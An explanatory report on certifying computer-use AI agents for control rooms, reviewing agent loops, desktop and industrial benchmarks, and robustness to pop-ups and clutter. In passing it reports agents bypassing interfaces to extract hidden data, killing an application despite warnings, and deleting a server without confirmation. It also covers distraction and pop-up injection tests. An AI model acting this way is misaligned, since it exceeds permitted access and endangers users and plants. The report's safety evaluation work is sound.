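# Certifying computer-use AI agents for control rooms and other safety-critical operator work

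## What would a computer-use agent do in a control room?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that perceives a graphical interface, usually through screenshots, and acts on it by clicking, typing and scrolling. Developers built these agents mainly for office work and web browsing, but in principle they could also use the control-room screens from which trained and authorised operators run power stations, electricity grids and factories. A mistake in a control room can damage equipment or hurt people, so industry and regulators check both the operators and the equipment beforehand. An agent fits neither category well because it is software doing an operator's job with controls designed for people.

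### The agent's loop

An agent consists of an AI model and an ordinary program around it, and only the program controls the computer directly. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer guide for the company's Claude models, describes how the two work together. A person gives an instruction in words. The program supplies a screenshot, and the model replies with an action, such as a left click at a pair of pixel coordinates or text to type. The program carries out the action and sends back a new screenshot. This repeats until the model replies without requesting an action or the program reaches a preset limit on turns. Claude can request 17 actions, including zooming in on small text and waiting up to 300 seconds. OpenAI documents much the same loop, but recommends letting its GPT-6 Astra model write short scripts that control the mouse and keyboard.

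Some details of this loop matter much more in a plant than in a spreadsheet. The model sees nothing between screenshots, so it misses a reading that jumps and settles again between two images. The model can also return several actions at once, which the program runs in order, stopping if one fails. On a plant screen, the program could select a valve, enter a value and confirm it before the model sees the screen again. Anthropic therefore tells developers who want a human to confirm consequential actions to put that check before each action in the batch. The program need only report "OK" for a click, and it can do so even when the click landed on the wrong valve, so such an error would not necessarily stop the batch.

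The remedy is to look again after acting, which agents do not always do. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking the result, and suggests instructing it to take and assess a screenshot after every step. OpenAI advises developers to check the actual outcome themselves rather than rely on the model's final answer.

An agent can perceive the screen in two ways. One is through an image, in which the model has to locate the right button, a skill called grounding. A simple scaling mistake can make this fail. If the program shrinks a large display before sending it to the model and doesn't scale the model's coordinates back up, every click lands in the wrong place. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* treats click accuracy as the foundation of computer use, because every step after a missed click fails.

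The other way for an agent to read a screen is through a structured list of its elements. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes agents that read a web page's HTML or the accessibility tree, a list of named buttons and fields that software exposes for tools such as screen readers. It also describes a halfway method, which lays labelled marks over the screenshot so that the model can pick a mark instead of estimating a position. In *Hybrid Computer Use*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the element list, the visual screen and code together, and every model they evaluated improved. An agent that selects from a list can't click just beside its target, but the list contains only what the software's developers put in it, so a pipe on a plant diagram that turns red when flow stops may have no entry.

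### The operator's work

Operators monitor and control the process through a human-machine interface (HMI), which has plant diagrams with live values, trend charts, a list of alarms and a set of controls. *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025) describes current industrial HMIs as relying on touch and deep menus, so an operator may have to go through several screens to find a value.

For most of a shift, automatic control loops hold pressures, levels and temperatures near their targets while the operator watches for drift. Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) reports that a manager at the automation company Honeywell told a user conference that operators can supervise hundreds of variables in steady conditions, but can actively follow only three to five during a startup or an upset. According to the same article, manual interventions can rise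 from a few an hour to hundreds. These figures are best treated as rough, because Honeywell sells a product meant to address the problem.

An alarm signals that something has crossed a limit and needs a response. The operator acknowledges it, works out the cause (one fault can set off many alarms) and opens the procedure for that condition. A procedure is a written sequence of steps, with checks that determine which branch to follow. In *A Traceable AI-Agent Operation Framework Using Graph-Based Procedures*, Park, McComb and colleagues (2026) describe following a procedure as a cycle of reading the state of the plant, comparing it with the procedure, judging which branch applies, then acting and verifying. Operators repeat this cycle under time pressure, sometimes with several procedures open. If the procedures are on paper, they also have to keep track of which steps they have finished.

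Acting usually means using a soft control, an on-screen button or field that sends a command to real equipment. To open a valve, the agent might have to select it, enter a position and confirm. Verifying means looking for the effect in the plant. A valve symbol that has changed colour may show only that the command was sent, whereas a rising flow reading downstream shows that water is moving.

A protection system, separate from the normal control equipment, backs all this up. When a limit is crossed, it brings the process to a safe state without waiting for the operator. In a typical pressurised-water reactor, if the water in the steam generators falls too low, the protection system drops the control rods to stop the chain reaction, and backup feedwater pumps start automatically. This limits the harm from many errors, human or otherwise, but not all. Many costly mistakes never cross a protection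 limit, and operators can undo what automatic equipment has started. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the emergency cooling came on by itself, and the operators cut it back because a misleading level reading led them to believe that the reactor system held too much water. An agent with an operator's controls could in principle do the same.

### Two tasks: an inspection round and a loss of feedwater

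The first task is a routine inspection round, in which someone reads a set of values and records them. *AutoGraph* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives a realistic example from a full-scope simulator of the HTR-PM, a Chinese nuclear plant with two reactors. The round has 29 checks in five groups. One check is whether parameter 2LBA10CP801C reads 13.86 MPa. To do this, the operator opens the flowchart module, then the nuclear island system, then the screen 2LABDW001, and finds the tag.

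None of that changes the plant, but the round is harder for an agent than it looks. The 29 checks include three tags that are identical except for a final A, B or C, and all three have an expected value of 13.86 MPa. An agent that read the wrong one would still report the right number, and a test that compared only numbers would mark it correct. Pressures are also listed in different units (one is 7018684.0 Pa, others are in kPa or MPa), so a careless transcription can be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more.

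Xiao and colleagues automated the round without an AI model choosing the clicks. They mapped the name, position and menu path of each element by hand, and their software then replayed the clicks. The software finished faster than six graduate students did, but the comparison did not measure accuracy. A computer-use agent would have the harder task of finding the path from what is on the screen. Its main attraction is that it would not need a map made in advance.

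The second task is restoring feedwater flow. Feedwater is the water that pumps send to a boiler or steam generator, where it absorbs heat and turns to steam. When the flow stops, this usual means of removing heat is lost, and the operator has limited time to respond. A wrong click during this task changes the plant. In the simulator procedure that Park and colleagues use, the feedwater control valve takes a setting between 0 and 1, and at step 2.3 the operator checks whether flow has returned. The procedure ends if it has and otherwise continues to step 3.1. The agent must therefore act correctly, read the effect correctly and choose the right branch. If it misreads the effect, it can end the procedure while the steam generator is still drying out.

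Park and colleagues built a prototype in which a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) proposes the next action from a list of 25, and a validation layer accepts or rejects it before it reaches the simulator. In a demonstration run, the layer accepted setting the valve to 1. It rejected a setting of 1.5 as out of range, and rejected a reactor trip because that step of the procedure didn't call for one. The four rejected actions were deliberate tests of the layer, and Park and colleagues state that the run is not evidence of how well the agent performs. The model received the simulator's state as data and never saw a screen. A computer-use agent would work with the whole interface, and if it typed 0.1 instead of 1, the setting would still pass a range check.

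### Why anyone would go through the screen

If a plant's software can exchange data and commands directly, using that connection is usually better than having an agent work through the screen. *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* proposes connecting a language model to machine controllers through OPC UA, an industry standard for this kind of exchange. The model then receives values as data instead of reading them from an image, and it cannot click in the wrong place.

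*Surfer 2* (2025), which presents an agent that works through the screen, argues for this approach because many tools have no programming interface and can only be used through their graphical one. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Hands Banks a Shortcut Around Billion-Dollar Core Rewrites* describes bank employees copying figures from decades-old terminals into web forms because the two systems cannot exchange data, and replacing the old system can take five years. Scripted software robots can do the copying, but they stop working when a button moves.

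The same problem is worse in factories. Yang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *IndusGCC*, recorded workers doing 448 tasks on industrial equipment, from welding to chemical synthesis, and found that people still commonly run such machines by mouse, keyboard or touchscreen. They add that closed industrial software often exposes neither a page structure nor an accessibility interface, for safety reasons. Without an element list, an agent would have to rely on pixels alone, which is more error-prone, where the argument for using an agent is strongest.

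Many plants keep their control networks off the internet, while the strongest AI models run in their developers' data centres. A computer-use agent can work through the screen when there is no software interface, but it still has to send screenshots to a model, so the plant must either open a connection or run a model on site.

### What "approved" and "reliable" would mean

Discussions of certifying an agent can conflate four different things. An evaluation measures how well an agent does on a set of tasks. Anyone can run one, and a good result doesn't authorize the agent's use. Equipment qualification shows that a particular piece of hardware or software will perform its function in the conditions it will meet at the plant, including faults. Operator licensing establishes that a particular person has the knowledge and training for the job, often at a named plant. Approval for use is a decision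 by whoever is responsible for safety at a plant that a particular system may do a particular task there within stated limits. Nearly all the published work on agents concerns evaluations, but a plant would need approval for use.

Evaluations mostly report the success rate, the share of attempts at a task that succeed; Yang and colleagues call it the most widely adopted measure. Two related measures look alike and pull in opposite directions. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

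pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

At p = 0.9 and k = 10, pass@k is practically 100% and pass^k is about 35%. Evaluators can estimate both from repeated runs. With c successes in n runs, the estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. An agent that succeeds in 8 runs out of 10 has an estimated pass@3 of 100% and an estimated pass^3 of 47%.

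Pass@k suits work that someone can check and discard, such as a draft of a program. Feedwater calls for pass^k, because the first wrong action has already changed the plant. The inspection round also calls for pass^k, because nobody repeats a reading that looks fine, even though repeating it would be harmless. If an agent gets each of the 29 checks right 99% of the time, independently, it completes the whole round without error only about 75% of the time.

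An average success rate can also hide how failures are spread across tasks. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails on a tenth has a success rate of 90%, and so does an agent that fails one time in ten on every task. A plant could perhaps use the first agent for the nine tasks, but the second is unreliable on all ten.

### Whether any agent has approval today

As of early December 2026, no computer-use agent is publicly known to be approved to control a power plant, grid or similar process through its operator interface. A company could be running one privately, but a nuclear plant could hardly do so without its regulator knowing.

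The nearest thing to a computer-use agent in a control room works from inside the control system. In June 2026 Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition, software agents that make recommendations and some automated decisions on the operator's behalf, after a live proof of concept at a petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. It planned to start selling the product in the third quarter. Control Global describes a more cautious system than the phrase "autonomous control rooms" in Honeywell's announcement suggests. The agents can take some actions unaided, such as replacing a drifting sensor's value with a calculated one. But the plant's own experts verify the response to each situation beforehand, and the AI does not compose responses while the plant is running. The system runs on site without an internet connection. Neither account mentions a regulator's approval. In November a report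 by the Emirati news agency WAM, *Borouge International accelerates AI, digitalisation deployment* (2026), still described the project as progress toward an AI-driven control room.

Nuclear plants are quickly adopting AI for other purposes. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes IEEE Spectrum's report that nearly all of the 94 US reactors have been offered the chance to integrate AI into their operations this year, and that most have accepted. The tool, NIVA, helps staff find and use documents, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). Research on the control room itself has so far leaned towards advice. For example, *NuHF Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure-support agent for digital nuclear control rooms. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) reports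 that Purdue University engineers recently adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically, a first for the United States, but automatic power control does not require an agent that reads a screen.

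## How well do agents operate ordinary and industrial software?

On short office tasks, the best agents now outscore people who are new to the software. They still fail to finish most tasks that take a person an hour or more, and their scores drop sharply on some operating systems. There is much less evidence on industrial interfaces, and almost all of it comes from recordings, simulators and virtual machines.

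### Short desktop tasks

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used benchmark for comparing agents. It consists of 369 tasks on a Linux desktop, using programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. When the agent stops, a script checks the end state, such as whether a spreadsheet contains the right table or Amazon's cookies are gone from the browser. The steps the agent took don't affect the score. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, for instance because the program lacks the feature the user wants, and an agent passes these by declaring that it can't do them.

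In tests by Xie and colleagues, people scored 72.4%, with a median time of just under two minutes per task. They were computer science students with basic software skills who had not seen the tasks or the software before, so their score is a baseline for capable beginners rather than for people trained on one set of screens. The best agent tested scored 12.2% using the accessibility tree, and the best agent that used only screenshots scored 5.8%.

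Some of the early failures came from errors in the benchmark. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that about ten people spent two months fixing more than 300 reported problems. Websites had changed, some instructions were ambiguous, and some scripts rejected correct answers. For example, one task asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document but didn't specify whether the blank line between them counted. On the repaired version, the best agent in July 2025 scored 60.8%. By June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5%, and in August *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reported 86.2% for an agent that used only screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Several developers now report above-human scores, according to *cua-speedrun* (2026).

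The comparison with people is a little unfair to the students, who attempted the tasks before the 2025 repairs. But the agents' lead is large enough that it probably isn't an artefact. The more relevant point for a control room is that the best agent still loses about a seventh of the available marks on tasks that take a beginner two minutes. (OSWorld gives part marks on some tasks, so this isn't exactly the share of tasks failed.)

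### Work that takes an hour or more

The same lab released a much harder benchmark in June 2026. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim through an old web portal. It has to read the policy, match receipts to bank charges, find an employee number in an earlier report and take account of an email that arrives partway through. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per workflow, compared with about 30 on the original OSWorld.

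OSWorld 2.0 scores agents in two ways on workflows that have about 27 checkpoints each. Full completion is the share of workflows in which the agent passes every checkpoint. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed, with some checkpoints weighted more than others. The best agent at release, Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the workflows and had a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 fully completed 13.0% and had a partial score of 49.5%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses full completion in its chart. Full completion is also the right figure for a plant, because an agent can pass almost every checkpoint and still miss a critical one.

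Developers have released stronger models since June, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now. Later results may be hard to compare with them. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for example, gives its agent a command line as well as the screen.

Opus 4.8 got its best result when it could send several actions at once. It averaged 482 tool calls over 103 turns, or nearly five actions for each look at the screen. With one action per turn, it completed 18.5% of workflows. That is only about two fewer workflows, so batching may not have helped it finish more work, but it nearly halved the number of turns. A developer would be tempted to leave batching on, even in a control room, where taking several actions without checking the screen is risky.

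The models also completed a smaller share of the longer workflows. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of the workflows that take a person less than 45 minutes, and no model finished any that take more than 163 minutes.

Agents failed mainly by dropping constraints from the instructions, missing messages that arrived while they were working, guessing when they should have asked the user, and submitting work without checking it. Clicking was a lesser problem. In a purchase-order workflow, a chat message overrode an earlier rule while the agent was reading another request, and the agent kept following the old rule. An operator faces a similar situation when a new alarm arrives in the middle of a procedure. Every model spent less than 7% of its activity on recovering from errors or repairing them.

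Across 216 runs, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also bypassed the visible interface on about a third of the tasks, for example by extracting hidden data from an application through the browser. One agent repeatedly killed LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about document recovery. GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its activity to code, files and programming interfaces rather than the screen. These results suggest that locking down an operator station would matter. Doing so would close most of these routes, so the benchmark may overstate how well such an agent would do with the screen alone.

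### Which steps go wrong

A script that checks only the end state can't show where a run failed. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) divides 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task. The agent can attempt most subgoals only after completing the one before. An AI judge (GPT-5.6-Sol) reads the whole run and decides which subgoals the agent completed. It agreed with human annotators on 94.1% of subgoals, almost as often as a second human did (95.6%). It was much worse than people at recognising that a subgoal was impossible, so the annotators decide which subgoals count.

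A task succeeds only if the agent completes every feasible subgoal. Opus 4.8 had the highest success rate at 77.7%, and the newer Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. GPT-5.6-Sol completed 93.1% of feasible subgoals but only 74.8% of tasks. Opus 4.8 completed fewer subgoals (86.7%) but more tasks, probably because its failures came early and lost it all the later subgoals, whereas GPT-5.6-Sol more often completed most of a task and missed something. Someone choosing between them for a plant would want to know which subgoals each one missed, which neither percentage shows.

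The subgoal records contain other things that a control-room engineer would care about:

- In a run that completed every subgoal, Opus 5 was stuck at one point for 59 steps, taking actions unrelated to its goal. In a document this wastes time, but on a plant screen each of those actions could be an operation that nobody asked for.
- Dragging is less reliable than clicking. For Opus 4.8, 92.5% of clicks moved the task forward but only 74.3% of drags and pointer movements did. For GPT-5.6-Sol the figures were 86.9% and 66.5%. Sliders on a plant display would call on the weaker skill.
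- Models differ greatly in how soon they give up on an impossible subgoal. Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on one and Claude Sonnet 5 spent 39.8. An operator who can't carry out a step should stop and report it.

### Other operating systems

OSWorld and OSWorld-Pro both run on Linux, and the platform matters a lot. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, November 2026) has 300 tasks, with 48 on each of six platforms and 12 that combine a desktop with an Android phone. The human testers again had basic software skills and had not seen the tasks before. They took about 68 steps per task on average. Agents saw only screenshots. When each platform and the combined set count equally, people succeeded 77.3% of the time and the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, 68.5%. When every task counts equally, GPT-6-Astra and Opus 5.5 nearly tie, with 201 and 200 tasks solved.

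The averages conceal an odd pattern:

| Platform | People | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | 95.8% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| Web | 76.9% | 87.5% (GPT-6-Astra) |
| Android | 72.6% | 81.3% (Opus 5.5) |
| Desktop and phone together | 83.3% | 83.3% (Opus 5.5) |
| Windows | 78.4% | 66.7% (GPT-6-Astra) |
| macOS | 79.8% | 54.2% (Opus 5.5) |
| iOS | 75.2% | 41.7% (Opus 5.5) |

People do about equally well on every platform. Gemini 4 Argon, which beats them by 21 points on Linux, succeeds on only 18.8% of the iOS tasks. Shen and colleagues adjusted the tasks to need similar numbers of human steps on each platform, so task length is unlikely to explain the low iOS score. Differences in training data are a plausible explanation. Wang and colleagues suggest this for open-weight models (ones that anyone can download), which did worst in their tests on uncommon versions of Linux.

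If that's right, a high OSWorld score mostly measures how well an agent uses Linux desktops and their programs. Many operator workstations run Windows, where the best agent already scores about 12 points below beginners. A plant's own displays are also far rarer in training data than anything in the table.

Some of the failures would be serious in a plant. In a simulated bank, an agent submitted the same transfer twice. In a travel-booking program, another made five confirmed bookings, but one was a duplicate and one the user wanted was missing. Agents also failed to save work that looked right on the screen. The equivalent for an operator is trusting a valve symbol's change of colour without checking the flow.

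### Industrial interfaces

The lowest scores on industrial software come from IndusGCC, the collection of 448 recorded factory tasks. Yang and colleagues tested eight language models on it, and success rates ranged from 0% to 22.7% depending on the model and the type of equipment. The highest rate was GPT-4's on chemical synthesis. No model exceeded 4.5% on welding.

These results are very weak evidence about computer-use agents, because none of the models operated any equipment. Software picked out key frames from each recording and extracted the text on the screen. A text-only model then wrote a complete script of mouse and keyboard actions, and GPT-4o judged whether the script would have the same effect as a reference script. GPT-4o and three other AI models had produced the references, and human experts had reviewed them. Since GPT-4o was also one of the eight models tested, it was partly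 judging its own work. Writing the whole script in advance removes the main advantage of a computer-use agent, which is that it can look at the screen after a click and correct itself. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Current agents might therefore do far better, although GPT-4o may have accepted scripts that would have failed on a real machine.

An agent can get most operations right and still fail most tasks. On software for controlling a robot arm, Grok 3 got 86.6% of the required operations right, but the judge found that only 4.5% of its scripts would have done the job.

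*InfraMind* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) had agents operate two platforms for managing data centres, with ten tasks on each, from checking for alerts to adding or deleting a server. Each agent tried each task three times, with a limit of 20 steps, and people checked the outcome. Three general-purpose agents succeeded in 43% to 60% of attempts on OpenDCIM, an open-source platform, and in 20% to 37% on Schneider Electric's EcoStruxure IT. The paper's own system, also called InfraMind, succeeded in 83.3% and 76.7%, respectively. These figures are rough because each agent made only 30 attempts per platform.

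InfraMind does better because it studies the software beforehand. It clicks each element, compares the screen before and after, and records what the element does. It then practises typical tasks and stores the routes that worked. Its success rate on OpenDCIM fell to 50.0% without the stored routes, and to 36.7% without the exploration as well. A small model that could run on site without an internet connection scored 80.0% and 66.7% once it had this knowledge, which is encouraging for plants that keep their control networks isolated.

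InfraMind explores software by clicking everything to see what happens. This would be unacceptable on a live plant, so it works in a virtual machine and restores a saved copy after each click. It also avoids elements that resemble those on a list of dangerous ones. In normal use, it asks a person to confirm hazardous actions. When told to delete a server, InfraMind stopped for confirmation, while the general-purpose agent UI-TARS went ahead.

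For a control room, a full-scope simulator could replace the virtual machine. Exploring the simulator might then automatically produce a map that links written procedures to paths through the control room's screens. Xiao and colleagues had to make such a map of a digital nuclear control room by hand for AutoGraph. AutoGraph only replays clicks from its map, so it has no success rate to compare with InfraMind's.

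Scientific instruments resemble plant equipment more than a data centre's management software does, because the operator adjusts something physical and watches the result. *LabOSBench* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used browser simulators of eight instruments, including electron microscopes and an X-ray diffractometer, and divided their workflows into 96 subtasks. When each subtask began from the correct state, the best agent, GPT-5.5 with a framework called GTA1, succeeded 81.4% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people.

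GPT-5.5 on its own averaged 72.6% on the separate subtasks but completed only 26.3% of full workflows, over ten runs on each instrument. It succeeded in 60% to 80% of runs on three instruments and never on the other five. Errors that build up over a long procedure explain much of the drop, but perhaps not all of it. On the X-ray diffractometer, GPT-5.5 completed the full workflow in 60% of runs, almost as high as its 62.5% pass rate on the isolated subtasks. Starting in the middle of a procedure may itself confuse an agent. That would be a problem in a control room, where an agent might well have to take over from a person partway through.

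Agents did worst where they had to adjust a control, judge the effect and adjust it again. The GTA1 agent passed 94.1% of the subtasks for preparing and handling samples, but only 63.6% of those for activating and aligning the instrument. Restoring feedwater depends on the same skill. The simulators are also easier than real instruments in some respects, because, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge, they don't fully capture hardware delays, uncertain calibration, safety constraints or real equipment failures.

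### Moving processes and permanent errors

In nearly all these tests, the software waits for the agent. OS-Omni allows up to 180 seconds for each step on a single platform, and nothing gets worse in the meantime. During a loss of feedwater, however, the water level keeps falling while the model computes its next action, so a correct action can come too late.

*OSWorld 2.0* comes nearest to testing this. In six of its workflows the screen changes continuously, and in ten the task itself can change while the agent is working. On a travel site, for example, a pop-up keeps moving. The agent sees the close button, picks the right coordinates and clicks where the button used to be. An agent can therefore fail because it reacts too slowly, even when it has understood the screen. But after a late click here it only has to click again, and no physical process drifts towards a limit in the meantime.

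Mistakes in these tests also have too few consequences. Xie and colleagues ran OSWorld in virtual machines, partly to prevent irreversible damage, and could restore the starting state for the next run. This is sensible for research, but the scores treat harmful and harmless failures alike. The agent that sent a bank transfer twice failed its task, but would have got the same score for sending nothing. *OSWorld 2.0* does check some workflows for side effects. In one case, an agent noticed that the disk was almost full but still downloaded 372 MB of audio, which used up the remaining space.

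A check of the end state can also pass a run that would be unacceptable in a plant. If an agent closes the feedwater valve by mistake, then notices and reopens it, the valve ends in the right position and the run counts as a success.

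## What do irrelevant pop-ups, delays and clutter do to agents?

Irrelevant pop-ups, delays and clutter usually make agents fail more often, and sometimes lead them to do things nobody asked for. The size of the effect varies a lot. One small model lost a tenth of its score in one test and more than half in another, probably because the two tests built their interruptions differently. There seems to be no comparable public test for control rooms, where the problem is harder because an interruption may be an alarm that needs a response.

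### What robustness means

A perturbation is a change to the screen, its timing or its response that leaves the task and its correct outcome unchanged. An agent is robust if it succeeds about as often with perturbations as without them. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, express this using the state of the computer (S), what the agent observes of it (O) and the transitions (T), which determine how an action leads to a new state. If R is the score for the end state, between 0 and 1, then expected success without and with perturbations is

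J(clean) = E[R given S, O, T]

J(perturbed) = E[R given C(S), C(O), C(T)]

where C is a perturbation. The first line averages over tasks, and the second over both tasks and perturbations. The loss is J(clean) − J(perturbed), and dividing it by J(clean) gives the relative loss. A fall from 80% to 60% is a loss of 20 points, or a relative loss of 25%.

A subtitle across a screenshot disturbs only the observation, a missing network connection disturbs the state, and a window that minimises itself between two actions disturbs the transitions. *AndroidReality* (2026), a robustness test for phone agents, describes transition disturbances as inserting an unexpected screen or redirecting the result of an action. These are probably the most important kind for a plant, where automatic controls and other people change things while the agent works.

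Resistance to attack is a different property from robustness, which is an average over things that go wrong by accident. An attacker looks for the one change that does the most harm, so resistance is measured by the lowest score over every C that the attacker could produce. An agent with a good average can still have a very low minimum. Sun and colleagues define resistance to attack differently, by how agents handle high-risk tasks such as illegal ones. The two properties are hard to separate in practice, and some of the perturbations below are close to hostile content.

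### Early tests on single screenshots

In *Caution for the Environment*, an early study of the problem, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) divided screen content into what is useful for the user's goal and what is distracting, meaning irrelevant and possibly suggesting another goal. They classed the agent's possible next actions as "gold" if they serve the user's goal, "distracted" if they follow the distraction, and "other" if they do neither.

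Each of the 1,198 test cases consisted of a goal and one screenshot. The screenshots showed 662 pop-up boxes on a shopping site, 250 search pages with a fake result, 176 product pages with a fake recommendation, and 110 chat windows in which other people's messages described a different action. GPT-4o chose a correct action about 74% of the time and followed the distraction 9% of the time. The weaker GLM-4v followed the distraction in 28% of cases.

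Ma and colleagues tested whether models follow distractions because they have trouble reading the screen. They gave the models a written list of the available actions, so that the models no longer had to find the buttons themselves. On the pop-up cases, nine of the ten models then followed the distraction more often, and GPT-4o's rate rose from 6.5% to 26.0%. The list may have acted partly as a suggestion, since it spelled out what the pop-up offered, but the result is still evidence that better vision alone won't solve the problem.

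These models are now more than two years old, and a test with one screenshot can't show whether an agent would notice its mistake and recover. *GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2025) still used recorded screens but took its problems from volunteers' ordinary computer use. Of its 5,318 tasks, 200 contain one of seven types of anomaly, such as a click that has no effect, a page that keeps loading or an unexpected login screen. It also gave agents two extra actions, waiting and calling for a human. Most benchmarks give no credit for calling for a human, though that would often be the right action in a control room.

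*D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in live Android apps, where a wrong response to an interruption has consequences. For example, when a map app asks for the user's location, accepting sends the agent to the settings screen, while refusing closes the app. The benchmark has 152 tasks in eight apps, and its interruptions include battery warnings, lost Wi-Fi and crashes. The performance of two agents designed for graphical interfaces fell by up to 33%.

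### AgentHijack: nine perturbations on a desktop

Sun and colleagues applied each of nine perturbations to all 369 OSWorld tasks, producing 3,321 perturbed tasks. Five affect what the agent sees: a pop-up, a changed screen resolution, coloured marks, a subtitle, and a second application with overlapping windows. Two are unexpected operations: an accidental button click and a shortcut that minimises every window. The other two, a blocked network connection and a locked screen, are faults present from the start.

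They tested nine models. The table shows success rates for five of them, chosen to cover the range of scores.

| Perturbation | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | UI-TARS-72B-DPO | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2% | 22.4% | 11.0% | 8.1% | 5.4% |
| Pop-up | 10.3% | 15.5% | 1.9% | 5.2% | 1.4% |
| Changed resolution | 11.7% | 14.3% | 6.4% | 7.0% | 4.8% |
| Marks | 23.3% | 20.4% | 9.5% | 6.6% | 2.6% |
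| Subtitle | 22.8% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 6.3% | 3.7% |
| Second application | 19.3% | 18.9% | 5.8% | 2.8% | 3.7% |
| Accidental click | 22.5% | 14.4% | 7.5% | 4.6% | 3.1% |
| Minimised windows | 20.8% | 15.2% | 8.3% | 2.8% | 4.8% |
| No network | 22.0% | 19.8% | 7.5% | 7.0% | 4.2% |
| Locked screen | 10.5% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 7.8% | 3.3% |
| Mean of the nine | 18.1% | 16.4% | 7.1% | 5.6% | 3.5% |

The relative loss, averaged over the nine perturbations, ranges from 21% for UI-TARS-7B-DPO to 65% for Llama 3.2 90B. The published averages include the clean score, so they make the losses look slightly smaller. Pop-ups caused the largest losses for five of the nine models, though the locked screen was almost as bad for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Marks and subtitles usually had little effect.

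The numbers need care, though, because several perturbations are odd on closer inspection:

- The pop-up exists only in the screenshot. Sun and colleagues' program draws it onto the image, so the agent can't close it, and a click on its OK button lands on whatever is really there. By default its text also tells the agent to click at particular coordinates, which is close to an attack.
- The program changes the resolution by resizing the screenshot. Unless it also converts the agent's coordinates back, this causes the scaling fault described earlier. No amount of skill on the agent's part would fix that.
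- The locked screen requires a password that the agent doesn't have, so most tasks become impossible. The points that remain may come largely from OSWorld's 30 impossible tasks (8.1% of the benchmark), where giving up counts as success. This could also explain why locking the screen cost Gemini almost nothing.

The clean scores are also very low. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and had to finish within 10 or 15 steps (the paper gives both figures). GPT-4o fell from 5.4% to 3.5% on average, a difference of about seven tasks. Current agents solve most of OSWorld, so these results are a poor guide to how much their scores would drop.

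Sun and colleagues found three failure patterns in runs by UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which are more useful than the percentages. First, visual clutter made the model's clicks less accurate. It clicked on pop-ups that weren't covering its target, missed buttons when there were marks on the screen, and worked in the wrong window when two applications were open.

Second, it misread changes that it hadn't caused. In one run it was creating a file when an accidental click opened a menu. It turned its attention to the menu and tried to save the file, which didn't exist yet. When all the windows were minimised, it concluded that its own last action had closed them. A control-room agent would constantly see changes it hadn't caused. If an automatic controller closed a valve just after the agent clicked on something else, an agent that makes this mistake would conclude that its click had closed the valve and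 might try to reopen it.

Third, it behaved as if everything was working when the task began. It kept trying to load pages without a network connection, and kept acting on a locked screen, until it ran out of steps.

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a related mistake in a simulated office. An agent had to message two colleagues separately, and its click to open the second conversation failed. The screen still showed the first person's name, but the agent assumed it had switched and sent the second person's password to the first.

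To remedy this, Sun and colleagues add a second model, the "onlooker", which describes each change on the screen in words and checks for faults before work begins. Together with extra training on perturbed screens, this raised UI-TARS-1.5-7B's average under perturbation from 18.1% to 22.3%. The gain somewhat overstates how much better the agent copes with perturbations. The training used 128 tasks from the benchmark, and on the locked screen the improved agent scored well because the onlooker reported the fault and the system then repaired it. An agent in a plant should report such faults, but reporting a fault doesn't show that the agent can work despite it. With the changed resolution, where there was nothing to report and perhaps nothing to be done, the agent improved by less than a point.

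### RealGUINoise: web pages and phones

The most thorough test so far is Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RealGUINoise*. It has 207 tasks, 172 on saved copies of real websites such as the BBC and Amazon and 35 in Android apps, and covers 42 kinds of what Wu and colleagues call noise. They sort the noise into four categories:

- Visual noise changes how things look or covers them up, for example with tiny text, blurring or a cookie banner.
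- Temporal noise affects when information becomes available. It includes slow loading, but also incoming phone calls, sudden redirects and a retry button that leads back to the same error.
- Behavioural noise changes how the interface responds, for example by making the page scroll in jumps.
- Logical noise makes the content ambiguous, contradictory or misleading.

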